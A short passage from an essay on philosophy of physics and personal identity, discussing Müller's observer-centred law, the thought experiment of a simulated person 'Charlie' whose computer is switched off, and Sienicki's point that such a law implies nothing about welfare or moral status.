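Müller's own position combines the two kinds of question. In his slides, he sets aside all questions about what the world is really made of and asks only what an agent should expect to observe. But his law is supposed to determine what *actually* happens to the agent, and he acknowledges that this conflicts with the usual view of physical reality. If Charlie exists only as part of the running program, switching off her computer will end her life, but if Müller is right, her life will go on almost exactly as before. Even then, Sienicki warns, it wouldn't follow that switching off the computer is morally harmless, because a law about which self states come next includes no premises about welfare or moral status.
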